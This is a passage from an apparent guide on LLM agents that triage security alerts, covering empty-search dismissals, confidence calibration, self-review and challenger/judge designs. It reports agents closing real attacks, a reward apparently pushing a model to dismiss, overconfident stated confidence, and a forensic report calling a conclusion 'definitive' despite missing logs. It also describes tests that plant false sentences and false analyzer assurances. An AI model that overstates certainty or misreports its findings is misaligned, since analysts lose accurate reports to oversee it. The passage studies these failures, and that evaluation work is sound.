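ReAct escalated fewer attacks with each empty search, from 86.5 percent when every search returned records to 11.9 percent after two empty searches. On harmless alerts, whether a search returned records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

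ReAct's extra searches did not help it. On the 120 attack alerts where both ReAct and Direct-Prompt retrieved records, they escalated similar numbers (79 and 85, respectively). ReAct did worse overall largely because it ended up with no records much more often than Direct-Prompt did.

These figures don't prove that the empty results caused the dismissals, because attacks with little related activity may be harder to recognize. But the tools were good enough to catch most of the attacks, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five approaches.

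The pooled counts show how much the record-free dismissals were worth. Five approaches investigated each alert once:

| | Attack-related | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 1,125 | 5,110 |
| Dismissed with no records returned | 211 | 937 |
| Share | 18.8% | 18.3% |

The likelihood ratio is 18.8 ÷ 18.3, or about 1.02. An attack was about as likely as a harmless alert to end in a record-free dismissal, so the dismissal was almost no evidence of whether an alert was harmless. Of the 1,148 alerts dismissed this way, 18.4 percent were attacks, compared with 18.0 percent of the whole sample, so dismissing alerts at random would have worked as well.

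Dismissals were more reliable when at least one search had returned records. Based on a calculation from the study's published scores, about 9 percent of the alerts dismissed in these cases were attacks. That is half the share in the sample and gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.44.

A SOC could easily overlook this problem. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack and the ratio is 1.02, 99.9 percent of record-free dismissals will be correct only because attacks are rare, but the agent will look reliable.

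The exact ratio probably won't carry over to other networks or to models newer than GPT-4.1. The alerts come from one scenario, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts concern scans of a web server for hidden pages or weaknesses. With a scan, the web request that triggered the alert may be the only evidence, so finding nothing around it is only weak evidence that no attack happened. An intruder who moves between servers usually leaves more traces, so finding none could be stronger evidence.

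### Whether models can judge coverage

Telling the agent that an empty result may not show that nothing happened helps only partly. Min and colleagues gave models pairs of questions that differed only in how complete the evidence was. In one type of question, a model has to say whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. The right answer is "no" if the model has the full index, and "unknown" if it has only the top 20 search results or the index of one track.

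The table shows the two kinds of error, first with a plain question and then with the rule spelled out:

| Model | False "no", plain | False "no", with rule | False "unknown", plain | False "unknown", with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 26.9% | 21.6% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 13.3% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 44.6% | 0.9% | 5.4% |

The rule reduced false "no" answers but did not eliminate them. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt cut them further, to 13.0 percent, but raised its false "unknown" answers to 30.6 percent. The models did worst when the text only implied that the evidence was partial, recognizing this in at most 28 percent of cases in the main test conditions. An empty SIEM result provides even less of a hint, since it doesn't show which servers were reporting.

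These are small models, and larger ones may do better. The researchers also had each model write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered, and whether the evidence was enough. When the final answer was wrong, the first mistake was most often in describing the evidence. In a SOC, ordinary code can supply that description. The harness can count the entries per server with every search and attach the result, so that the agent reads "no matches; FS-03 sent no entries after 01:50" instead of "no matches".

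### Requiring more evidence to dismiss than to escalate

Dismissing an alert should take at least as much evidence as escalating it, because dismissal normally ends the review. But Tsegai and colleagues found that four of the five approaches retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, though the approaches made about as many searches in both cases.

The costs of the two errors suggest how strict the rule should be. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is an attack, *L* the cost of missing one, and *c* the cost of a needless escalation. Dismissing is the cheaper choice only if

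*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If a needless escalation takes an analyst 15 minutes and a missed attack does harm equal to 500 analyst hours, *L* is 2,000 times *c*, and the SOC should dismiss an alert only when *p* is below about 0.05 percent. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, the investigation has to roughly halve the odds of an attack before the SOC can dismiss the alert, which requires a likelihood ratio of 0.5 or less. A dismissal without records that has a ratio of 1.02 is well above that limit.

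A strict rule can take up a lot of analysts' time. In a SOC with 20,000 alerts a day, escalating another 5 percent would add 250 hours of work each day. The agent should therefore search further before it escalates for lack of evidence, since its searches cost much less than an analyst's time.

Tsegai and colleagues built such a rule into AIDA, an agent that also uses separate model calls to challenge and judge each conclusion. AIDA can dismiss an alert only if it has evidence that the activity was harmless or its investigation is complete enough to justify closing the alert. It made 4.8 searches on average before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It missed 3.1 percent of attacks and escalated about 230 of the 1,247 alerts, compared with 106 to 175 for the other approaches. Only about 12 of those 230 were harmless, but nearly a fifth of the sample was attack-related. Harmless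 alerts would make up much more of the extra work where attacks are rare.

Newer models also close alerts they should escalate. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Gemini 4 in a simulated company network. The model reduced false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. As a result, 12 of the 39 attacks the system had detected disappeared from the analysts' queue. The study doesn't attribute these errors to empty results.

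Canale then limited which alerts a model could close. The harness accepts a dismissal only if the alert's risk score is below 0.9 and the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9. With a smaller Gemini model, the limits reduced lost attacks from 17 to 11 but raised false alarms from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. In three simulations, a fuller system with better detection rules and Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks that depended on the model's decision, but it lost four of 23 in three more simulations.

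Training can also make a model too willing to dismiss. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to an analyst earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it was not. Closing an alert therefore earns more on average whenever

(1 − *p*) − *p* > 0.5 × *p*,

that is, whenever *p* is below 40 percent. In the cost example above, the limit was 0.05 percent. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36 percent of alerts about kinds of attack it had not seen. After it, the share was higher in all six runs, between 43 and 86 percent. Canale suggests the reward as a likely cause but could not test this directly. Raising the penalty for closing an attack fivefold gave mixed results.

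## Reading and testing the agent's confidence statements

In one of Canale's tests, the harness let a model close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. A rule like this requires that the stated confidence have a definite meaning and that the SOC has compared it with how often the model is right.

Suppose the agent in the invented case attaches "90% confidence" to claim 6, that whoever logged in at 02:14:07 also made the archive. The figure could mean that the claim has a 90% chance of being true, that the evidence for it is good, or that the agent searched almost everywhere it could. An agent can search thoroughly and still find only an account name and a gap of 17 minutes.

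AIDA, the alert-handling agent built by Tsegai and colleagues, uses a single confidence field for several meanings. Under its instructions, the model call that makes the final decision should give 0.8 or more only if the evidence directly supports the verdict, 0.5 to 0.7 if the verdict is the most likely one but the evidence is thin, and less than 0.5 if it has to decide without evidence it would need. If it requests another round of searches instead, the field holds its confidence that more searching will help. These instructions discourage overclaiming, but someone who later reads "0.6" in the record can't tell whether it is a 60 percent chance or a rating of the evidence.

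### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence analysis

US intelligence agencies have the same problem. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees those agencies, separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. Likelihood has a fixed scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
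| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts are not allowed to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. They also have to explain what causes the uncertainty, separate information from assumptions, and consider other explanations. Where appropriate, they list indicators that would change the judgment.

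The likelihood scale is easy to adopt, but the confidence levels have worked less well. NIU (2024), a US National Intelligence University paper written in 2019, found that agencies used different criteria for high, moderate and low confidence, that most reports seemed to default to "moderate", and that senior readers were confused. The paper calls likelihood and confidence "separate but not separable", because the same factors affect both. As an example of a nonsensical statement, it gives a low-confidence judgment that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow.

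In a SOC, however, that combination is common. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, an unexamined alert is almost certainly harmless. That likelihood comes entirely from the base rate, and the agent may have no evidence about the alert itself. A report therefore needs to list the evidence and the gaps, because a single word such as "moderate" doesn't show them.

### A form for claim 6

A confidence statement can give the likelihood as a number or a term from the scale, and describe the rest in words. For claim 6 it might look like this:

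| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The session that opened at 02:14:07 created the archive at 02:31 |
| Likelihood | 70% (likely) |
| Evidence for | Both log entries name the same service account, and the archive appeared 17 minutes after the logon |
| Evidence against | The account can have several sessions open at once, and scheduled jobs on FS-02 also use it |
| Not examined | Program starts, which FS-02 does not record; the account's other sessions; archives on earlier nights |
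| Would raise the likelihood | A record that links the archive to this session |
| Would lower it | Another session open at 02:31, or an archive at the same time on earlier nights |

Each piece of evidence still needs its own citation. The 70 percent is a judgment, and another analyst might say 60, but both would know what they disagree about. From "90% confidence" alone, the reader would not learn that nobody had looked at earlier nights.

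The reviewer can also use the last two rows to decide what to check next. Searching the previous two weeks for archives created around 02:31 takes a few minutes. The search might find one every night. The chance of seeing that pattern is perhaps 90 percent if a scheduled job made this archive, but perhaps 5 percent if the 02:14:07 session made it, because the pattern would then be a coincidence. The odds for claim 6 would fall from 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, to 2.33 × 0.05 ÷ 0.9, or 0.13. This is a probability of about 11 percent, so "likely" would become "very unlikely".

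### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its findings that prove true. Of the findings it states at 90 percent, about 90 in 100 should hold. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a true finding and 0 for a false one:

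Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)².

Lower is better. Suppose an agent states 100 findings at 90 percent and 78 hold. The table compares its score with the score it would have had if it had stated 78 percent each time:

| Stated confidence | 78 true findings | 22 false findings | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78 × 0.10² = 0.78 | 22 × 0.90² = 17.82 | 18.60 ÷ 100 = 0.186 |
| 78% | 78 × 0.22² = 3.78 | 22 × 0.78² = 13.38 | 17.16 ÷ 100 = 0.172 |

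The false findings account for most of both scores. Correcting the 12-point overstatement lowers the Brier score by only 0.12², or about 0.014. The remaining 0.172 comes from giving every finding the same confidence. Because the Brier score depends on more than calibration, scores from an easy task and a hard one aren't comparable.

Many studies also report the expected calibration error. Computing it means grouping findings by stated confidence, taking the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of findings that hold, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. In the example, the error is 0.12 when the stated confidence is 90 percent and zero when it is 78 percent.

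### A calibrated average and the finding that is wrong

If 78 of an agent's 100 findings are true and it gives 78 percent confidence for every one, its calibration error is zero, but a reviewer can't tell from the confidence statements which 22 are false. Checking 30 findings at random would uncover six or seven of the false ones on average.

Now suppose the agent assigns 90 percent confidence to 70 findings about identities and counts, of which 63 hold, and 50 percent to 30 findings about causes, of which 15 hold. The average confidence is still 78 percent and the calibration is still perfect, but the Brier score drops to 0.138. A reviewer who checks the 30 less certain findings will find 15 of the 22 errors. The other seven are among the findings at 90 percent, where the confidence score can't distinguish them from the 63 true ones.

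In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate whether a proposed code fix would work. For GPT-5.2 Codex, a standard statistical correction reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it did not change how the estimates ranked the fixes. Given one fix that worked and one that failed, the model rated the working fix higher only about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The corrected estimates were therefore right on average but still nearly useless for choosing which fixes to check.

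### How well stated confidence tracks correctness

A model's confidence can appear in the probabilities it assigns to each word, in a number it writes, or in hedging such as "possibly". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one of these and poorly on another. Analysts read the written numbers and the hedging, so a SOC should test the calibration of both.

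*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) provides the most direct security evidence. In this study, models extracted attacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from published intrusion reports. For two low-cost models, average stated confidence ranged from about 80 to more than 90 percent, but only 5 to 32 percent of the extracted items were correct. A more expensive model, GPT-6.1-Sol, did no better, with a calibration error between 0.63 and 0.94.

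Strict scoring widens the gap, because an item counted as wrong unless the answer key listed it as a main feature of that attack. Qian estimates that about 66 percent of the errors were background mentions, such as a vulnerability from an older attack, and another 20 percent were relevant items missing from the key. Only about 1 percent had no support in the text. The models may have been right to be confident that the report mentioned an item, but not that the attackers had used it. An investigation agent can make the same mistake with the background section of an alert.

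Qian then added one false sentence to each of 45 test cases, linking an invented vulnerability to the attack. The two low-cost models accepted the link in 96 and 100 percent of cases and reported about the same confidence for the invented vulnerability as for the real one. When Qian instead wrote that the vulnerability was unrelated to the attack, one model still linked it in 27 percent of cases and the other in about 4 percent. A model that reads only the report can't check whether a sentence in it is true, so its confidence depends on what the text contains. This matters in a SOC because intruders can write to some of the logs an agent reads.

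In two other studies, agents used tools to do longer tasks. Kaddour and colleagues had agents review code fixes written by the same model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), agents answered finance questions by searching a folder of mostly irrelevant documents. The table shows the agents' average stated confidence and the share of fixes or answers that were correct. For the finance questions, it includes only answers given with at least 90 percent confidence.

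| Task | Model | Stated | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fixes | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Code fixes | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Code fixes | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Finance questions | GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 81% |
| Finance questions | Fable 5 | 94% | 89% |

In a test of only 41 questions, each asked three times, Fable 5 was close to well calibrated. It rarely stated low confidence, but those statements were informative, since only one of its six answers below 60 percent was correct. GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90 percent confidence for nearly every answer, so its confidence hardly separated correct answers from wrong ones. Across six models, 72 percent of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 percent or more. That share falls to about half under a revised scoring, because the original grader had rejected some correct answers over their wording.

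Models can do well on easier formats. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, and the best two scored 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer scored 0.105 despite answering only 70.5 percent correctly. But five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was newer than several models that scored better, so a SOC should repeat its own test whenever it changes models.

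An overconfident model may still give higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found this in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, which tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open mathematical conjectures. The model's probabilities were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it went on to resolve. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its success on short programming tasks, though most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models' rankings were barely better than chance. How well a model ranks its own work seems to depend on the task, and none of these studies tested intrusion investigations.

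A drop in an agent's confidence during a run can also be misleading. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for confidence estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each coding task. Confidence fell in 71 percent of GPT's runs and 97 percent of Claude's, by similar amounts whether the run later succeeded or failed. A harness that escalated a case whenever the agent's confidence dropped would escalate sound investigations along with bad ones.

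Qian also measured confidence by running each extraction five times and calculating the share of runs that returned each item. For vulnerabilities, this cut the calibration error from between 0.84 and 0.94 to between 0.16 and 0.21, and it generally ranked items better than the model's stated confidence did. However, 11 of the first 13 attacker groups in one such ranking were wrong because the model had repeatedly attached a real name to the wrong attack.

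### Hedged verdicts in the university SOC

The agent in the university SOC marked 40 of its 108 drafts as uncertain. According to Banstola and colleagues, analysts closed 26 of these tickets as benign and two as malicious, and left 12 uncertain.

Of the 26 benign tickets, 15 were raised because a device had contacted a domain whose name fit the default pattern of Cloudflare's tunnel service. A tunnel would be alarming on a company file server, but students at the university run their own devices and often set up tunnels. The analysts knew this, but the agent could not have learned it from any of its tools.

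When only the agent or only the analyst was uncertain, analysts kept most of the draft. The final report typically matched 96 percent of the draft's text, compared with 97 percent when the verdicts agreed and 68 percent when one said malicious and the other benign. But on 26 tickets, not necessarily from this group, analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty before filing. They also removed the recommended action from 24 of the 40 uncertain drafts, compared with 10 of the 30 that called the activity malicious.

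These figures don't show that the agent was too cautious, because the analysts had read the drafts before deciding and nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. One of the 15 tunnels could have belonged to an intruder, and its ticket would look the same as the others.

If an analyst deletes the uncertainty, anyone who later reopens the case sees "benign" and can't tell whether a log entry settled the question or the analyst relied on what students usually do. The SOC should keep the agent's original statement and have the analyst add the reason for overruling it, such as "registered student device; students often run these tunnels". Analysts would then know not to apply the verdict to the same alert on a payroll server.

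Once analysts have written such reasons down, the harness can give them to the agent. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier system, which had no record of normal activity on the machines it investigated, had described routine monitoring commands as reconnaissance by an intruder. Their own system, ANCHOR, compares each event with a baseline from the same environment. When they removed parts of ANCHOR one at a time, removing the baseline reduced the quality of its reports the most.

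### When a threshold can route work

A confidence threshold is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm. If an agent gives claim 6 a confidence of 70 percent, the harness can have the agent search the earlier nights before a person reads the report. A SOC with time to check only 20 findings can start with the least certain ones that affect a decision. Zheng and colleagues use a threshold to limit the spread of errors. Only high-confidence findings enter the memory that ANCHOR consults later in the investigation, although these can still include mistakes made with high confidence.

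The SOC has to set the threshold from its own results. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) warns that a threshold on uncalibrated scores may not match the real risk. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) uses labeled attack alerts to set the threshold. Its system lists every attack technique whose probability passes the threshold. If the list has exactly one technique, software assigns it to the alert. Otherwise, an analyst decides. Qian found that fixed thresholds did not carry over to a newer set of reports, so a SOC needs to recheck its threshold when its logs, alerts or model change.

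The SOC tests the agent's stated confidence by comparing it with the outcomes of findings that people have checked, separately for each type of claim. If 78 of 100 findings prove correct, the true rate is probably between 69 and 85 percent, which is enough to show that a stated confidence of 90 percent is too high. If eight of ten prove correct, the range is 49 to 94 percent, which is too wide to show much. The sample must include findings that the agent stated with high confidence, because checking only the doubtful ones won't show how often the confident ones are wrong.

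Closing alerts on the agent's confidence alone is much harder to justify. In the earlier cost example, dismissing an alert made sense only if the chance of an attack was below 0.05 percent, so the agent would have to be more than 99.95 percent sure that the alert was harmless. If a perfectly calibrated agent is 90 percent sure, the chance of an attack is still 10 percent, which is 200 times that limit. To show that the agent's surest dismissals meet the limit, a SOC would have to check about 6,000 of them and find no missed attacks.

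In AIDA, the model call that makes the final decision weighs the evidence and does not use the stated confidence as a threshold. Tsegai and colleagues describe an alert for seven successful logins to one mail account from one internal address within three minutes. An earlier model call had labeled this an attack with 0.95 confidence. The retrieved logs contained no failed logins and no logins from outside, and a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The final call correctly judged the alert harmless.

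A finding needs a citation even when the agent states it with high confidence. An agent could give 95 percent confidence to claim 2, which names the wrong workstation. The percentage gives a reviewer nothing to look up, but they can follow the citation to the lease time, which shows that the workstation is wrong.

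## Using a second model to challenge the findings

A SOC can have a model check a report for mistakes in three ways before a person reads it. The agent can review its own work, a separate model call can review the report and its evidence, or a separate call can run new searches to try to prove the report wrong. The separate call may use the same model as the agent, but its input leaves out the agent's earlier reasoning.

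Five claims in the invented report are wrong or poorly supported, and the three designs can't all find the same ones:

| Claim | What would expose the problem | Did the agent already have it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2. The address was WS-114 | The lease in the cited entry starts at 03:05, after the logon | Yes |
| 3. There were 43 failed logons | 18 records that arrived after the agent's query | No |
| 6. Whoever logged in made the archive | Archives at 02:31 on earlier nights, if there are any | No |
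| 7. The intruder touched no other server | FS-03 sent no entries after 01:50 | No |
| 8. The intruder got in by phishing | No record in the evidence mentions an email | Yes |

A reviewer that only reads the evidence could reject claims 2 and 8. It could also point out that the agent never looked at earlier nights or checked whether every server was sending logs, but someone would still have to run those searches.

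### When the agent reviews itself

Two of the five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues tested on ALERT-BENCH, their replay of a staged attack, include a self-review. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its verdict and revises it. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes questions about its verdict, answers them and then revises. The study scores the verdicts before and after with F1, which combines two measures:

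precision = attacks escalated ÷ all alerts escalated

recall = attacks escalated ÷ all attacks

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both measures are high. Both reviews lowered it:

| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed | 95 | 157 |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 16 | 25 |
| Right verdicts broken | 79 | 132 |
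| F1 before review | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| F1 after review | 0.550 | 0.371 |

Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into dismissals, and the number of attacks it escalated fell from 121 to 67.

The reviews did have some ability to pick out errors. By a calculation from the published scores, Self-Refine had 117 wrong verdicts and 1,130 right ones before its review, which then changed 14 percent of the wrong ones and 7 percent of the right ones. With almost ten right verdicts for every wrong one, that was nowhere near enough. A review improves the results only if

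wrong verdicts × share corrected > right verdicts × share broken.

If an agent is right 90 percent of the time, a review improves its accuracy only if it is more than nine times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one.

The results were probably poor because the model was rereading the same material. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine retrieved no new record and only reinterpreted what it already had. A model that has to find fault with a verdict can usually find something, such as a successful login that could in theory be an intruder's. Its earlier reasoning is also still in its input, so it may repeat a misreading. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier research in which models without outside feedback generally failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. It also cites work in which models gave up correct answers in response to invalid objections.

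### How AIDA separates the roles

AIDA, the agent Tsegai and colleagues designed in response, uses separate model calls for the investigation, the challenge and the decision. All three calls use an append-only ledger of the evidence and earlier conclusions.

1. The investigator requests up to five searches. Ordinary program code runs them and records whether each one returned records, matched nothing or failed.
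2. The investigator commits to a verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it. If it has used all five searches, it has to commit with what it has.
3. The challenger receives the alert, the verdict, the stated confidence and the evidence, but not the investigator's private reasoning. It first checks that the facts in the verdict appear in the evidence. It can then object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that a specific piece of evidence is missing.
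4. The judge reads the evidence, the verdict and the objection. It either decides or names the missing evidence and sends the case back for another round. After three rounds, it has to decide.

For claim 2, the challenger would receive the conclusion "the address was WS-114" alongside a lease that starts 51 minutes after the logon, but not the reasoning the investigator used to justify the match.

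AIDA ran on the same 1,247 alerts as the other approaches, with the same model and search tools. It escalated 218 of the 225 attack alerts and 12 harmless ones, sending 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts. Its precision was 0.948, its recall 0.969 and its F1 0.958. The best earlier approach had an F1 of 0.744 and missed 40.4 percent of attacks, compared with 3.1 percent for AIDA.

The challenge reduced false escalations from 43 to 12, but it did not cause the drop in missed attacks. The judge overruled the investigator on 31 alerts, all of them false escalations. It never reversed a dismissal, so the investigator must have escalated the same 218 attacks before the challenge.

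The investigator's own searches and instructions probably explain most of the drop. The instructions include advice to try other searches when one comes back empty, and a warning that the alert may hold the only sign of a scan. That advice suits a test in which nearly all the attack alerts came from scans, and Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. But AIDA also did well with the same instructions on a second recording with more varied attacks, escalating 19 of 20 attack alerts with an F1 of 0.927.

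### What the judge adds

Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA with its roles removed one at a time (an ablation), using 300 alerts that included 54 attacks. The error counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Who makes the decision | Missed attacks | False escalations | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Challenger, no judge | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
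| Judge, no challenger | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| Judge, after a challenge (full AIDA) | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The only statistically clear difference from the full system is that false escalations rose from one to nine when the challenger made the final decision. As with Self-Refine, a model that had to look for faults and then judge them raised too many alarms, so a SOC that adds a challenger should have something else make the final decision.

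The case for the challenger itself is weaker. Adding it to the judge raised F1 by only 0.006, which could easily be chance, and more than doubled token use. A SOC could reasonably start with a judge that reads the evidence afresh, and add a challenger only if doing so improves the SOC's own results.

### Challengers that gather fresh evidence

AIDA's challenger can't search, but it can request more evidence. In the main test, the judge decided every case in the first round, so the results hardly test the third design.

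Some forensic agents do go back to the evidence. SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) describes examples from the contest that Mulder won. In Protocol SIFT++, a second agent called the Skeptic reruns tools and tries to refute the first agent's findings. The system had confirmed a rootkit, malware that hides inside the operating system, but withdrew the finding as a symbol artifact after an independent rerun. Memory-analysis tools use a table of symbols to locate the operating system's internal structures, and the wrong table can make healthy memory look altered. The new run was a more convincing check than rereading the first output would have been.

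Another entry, TRUDI, received a briefing that included planted indicators about an intrusion across eight machines. It ran a command to look for them, got an empty result and, at its 54th tool call, rejected the briefing. That was the right conclusion here, but an empty result can also mean that the search missed something.

*mulder*, the documentation for the winning agent, describes an "Alternative Narrative" phase before the final report. The agent writes down other explanations for the evidence and searches for records that contradict its main account. It also lists the available tools it didn't use and the sources that no finding cites. In the invented case, it might test whether a nightly backup job made the archive, and notice that no finding cites FS-03's logs. The harness then checks that the agent ran these audits, but this doesn't show that the agent chose good alternatives. In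 the NIST practice case, false claims still reached the final reports after this phase.

SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone* mentions another finalist that reinvestigated and withdrew four of its own false positives. These are all individual successes that contest judges noticed. SANS Institute doesn't report how many correct findings the challengers withdrew, so nobody can tell whether they fixed more errors than they introduced.

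Repeating a check also helps only if the challenger changes something, such as the tool, its settings or the data source. If the challenger reruns the agent's DHCP query for claim 2 unchanged, it will get WS-114 again.

New information can also come from people. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, gave the agents in its own SOC the investigation guide for each detection rule, data about the user, and analysts' reasons for closing similar cases in the previous 30 days. The agents' verdicts then matched the analysts' in 92 percent of cases, up from 60 percent with the same model. The figure may overstate accuracy, because analysts can see the agent's verdict first and accept it with one click. Even so, the increase is large, and it came from added information rather than another round of review.

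### Models check alarms more than reassurances

A challenger that runs tools also has to judge whether their output is correct. Liu and Gao studied this in a different task, auditing C and C++ functions for vulnerabilities. Each model received notes from a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it. The researchers planted false assurances that a vulnerable function contained a safety check it lacked, and false alarms that a repaired function lacked a check it had. They compared the results with those from true notes about the same operations.

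Across 11 model configurations, false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The models tended to look for the check, find it and reject the note. False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, though some models barely reacted. The model deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80 percent of its answers to false alarms and 28 percent of its answers to false assurances.

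The model, deepseek-chat, found most of these errors when prompted in a separate call only to check each note against the code. It refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms, but only 2 percent of the true assurances.

Instructions in the main prompt were a less reliable fix. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection of vulnerable functions from 64 to 82 percent in the first test, but only from 38 to 45 percent on new functions, which could be chance. Checking the notes in a separate call and then showing the auditing model which ones the code contradicted raised detection from 54 to 66 percent on unseen functions. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could be chance.

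Code audit findings are easier to check than intrusion findings. The model can see the whole function and disprove a note by reading it, whereas an investigation agent may need another query or a log that no longer exists. The false notes were also invented for the experiment, and real tools make different mistakes. Still, SOC tools produce many assurances, such as "no malware found", "known administrator tool" or "no matches". AIDA's review overturned 31 false alarms but none of the seven wrong dismissals, which fits the same pattern, though seven cases are too few to prove much.

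To apply the method, a SOC can have the harness extract each reassuring statement that a dismissal depends on and send it, along with the raw records, to a separate model call. For claim 7, the question would be "Which servers sent logon events between 22:40 and 09:00?" rather than "Is this report correct?" The answer would show the gap on FS-03.

### Shared blind spots and missing logs

AIDA missed one attack alert in the second recording because the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once in a scan. The search returned only the original alert, and the investigator, challenger and judge all read that one record and agreed to dismiss it. Three of the seven misses in the first recording were even harder to catch. Each log line differed from one produced by harmless activity only in its timestamp and process number, so a reviewer would need other records to tell the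 two apart.

Separate calls to one model also share the same gaps in knowledge. A different model might detect things the first one misses, but Tsegai and colleagues did not test a mix of models. Their results suggest that the model is only part of the problem, because all five earlier approaches missed the same 26 attack alerts, and AIDA escalated 23 of them using the same model.

Missing logs limit every design. *Digital Forensic Investigation Report* (2026), which Mulder generated, examines a Windows workstation whose remote desktop service was open to the internet. On 16 November 2020, attempts to guess its passwords came from four outside addresses. The report calls its finding that these attempts failed a "definitive determination". But the security log for that day, which would normally record a successful logon, was missing, and the archived logs ended on 6 November.

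The conclusion depends mainly on the last-login times of the two active accounts, which both predate the attack. That is good evidence, and the conclusion may well be right, but some of the other evidence is much weaker than the report suggests. The copy of the computer's memory was made at about 02:36, and the last recorded password failure came at 02:50, so the copy can't show what happened in between. The report also treats an empty search of the archived logs as support, although those logs end ten days before the attack.

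Mulder found the gap, and the report lists it as a separate finding, but the wording of the conclusion doesn't reflect it. An accurate conclusion would have been "No sign of a successful logon, but the security log for the attack is missing." A harness can enforce such caveats by attaching each known gap to the claims that depend on the missing source, so that the agent can't call those claims definitive.

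### Where to spend the extra calls

With GPT-4.1, AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with just under 2 cents for the simplest approach. For 20,000 alerts a day, that is about $2,200 instead of $320. The challenge and judgment steps use roughly four fifths of AIDA's tokens and would have cost about $110 on the 1,247 test alerts. They removed 31 false escalations. At 15 minutes each, that saves analysts nearly eight hours, so the two steps are probably worth the cost.

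Switching to a cheaper model can cancel the benefit of review. AIDA scored an F1 of 0.952 on the 300 alerts when all its roles ran on Qwen3.5 9B, a small model with downloadable weights. With Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost the same size, it scored 0.098, and the further rounds triggered by the judge corrected 18 verdicts but made 33 correct ones wrong. A SOC that changes the model behind any role should repeat the comparison of verdicts before and after review.

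The SOC can also limit its review to escalated alerts. The investigator escalated 261 of the 1,247 alerts, and all 31 corrections were among them. Reviewing only those alerts would have produced the same corrections for about a fifth of the review cost. The investigator dismissed the other 986 alerts, including the seven missed attacks, and a second reading of the same records changed none of those decisions. For dismissed alerts, the money is probably better spent on new searches, such as ones that cover a wider time range, query a second log source or count the entries from each server.

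## What human reviewers catch and where to require their approval

Analysts in the university SOC ran 1.4 percent of their tickets through the agent in the first four weeks and 47.9 percent in the last four. The early drafts gave lookup results as text, which analysts would not accept even though it was correct. One insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. Banstola and colleagues then had the agent's tools attach a screenshot of each result, and saw the largest shift in adoption of the deployment. On 90 percent of the later tickets, analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in their final report.

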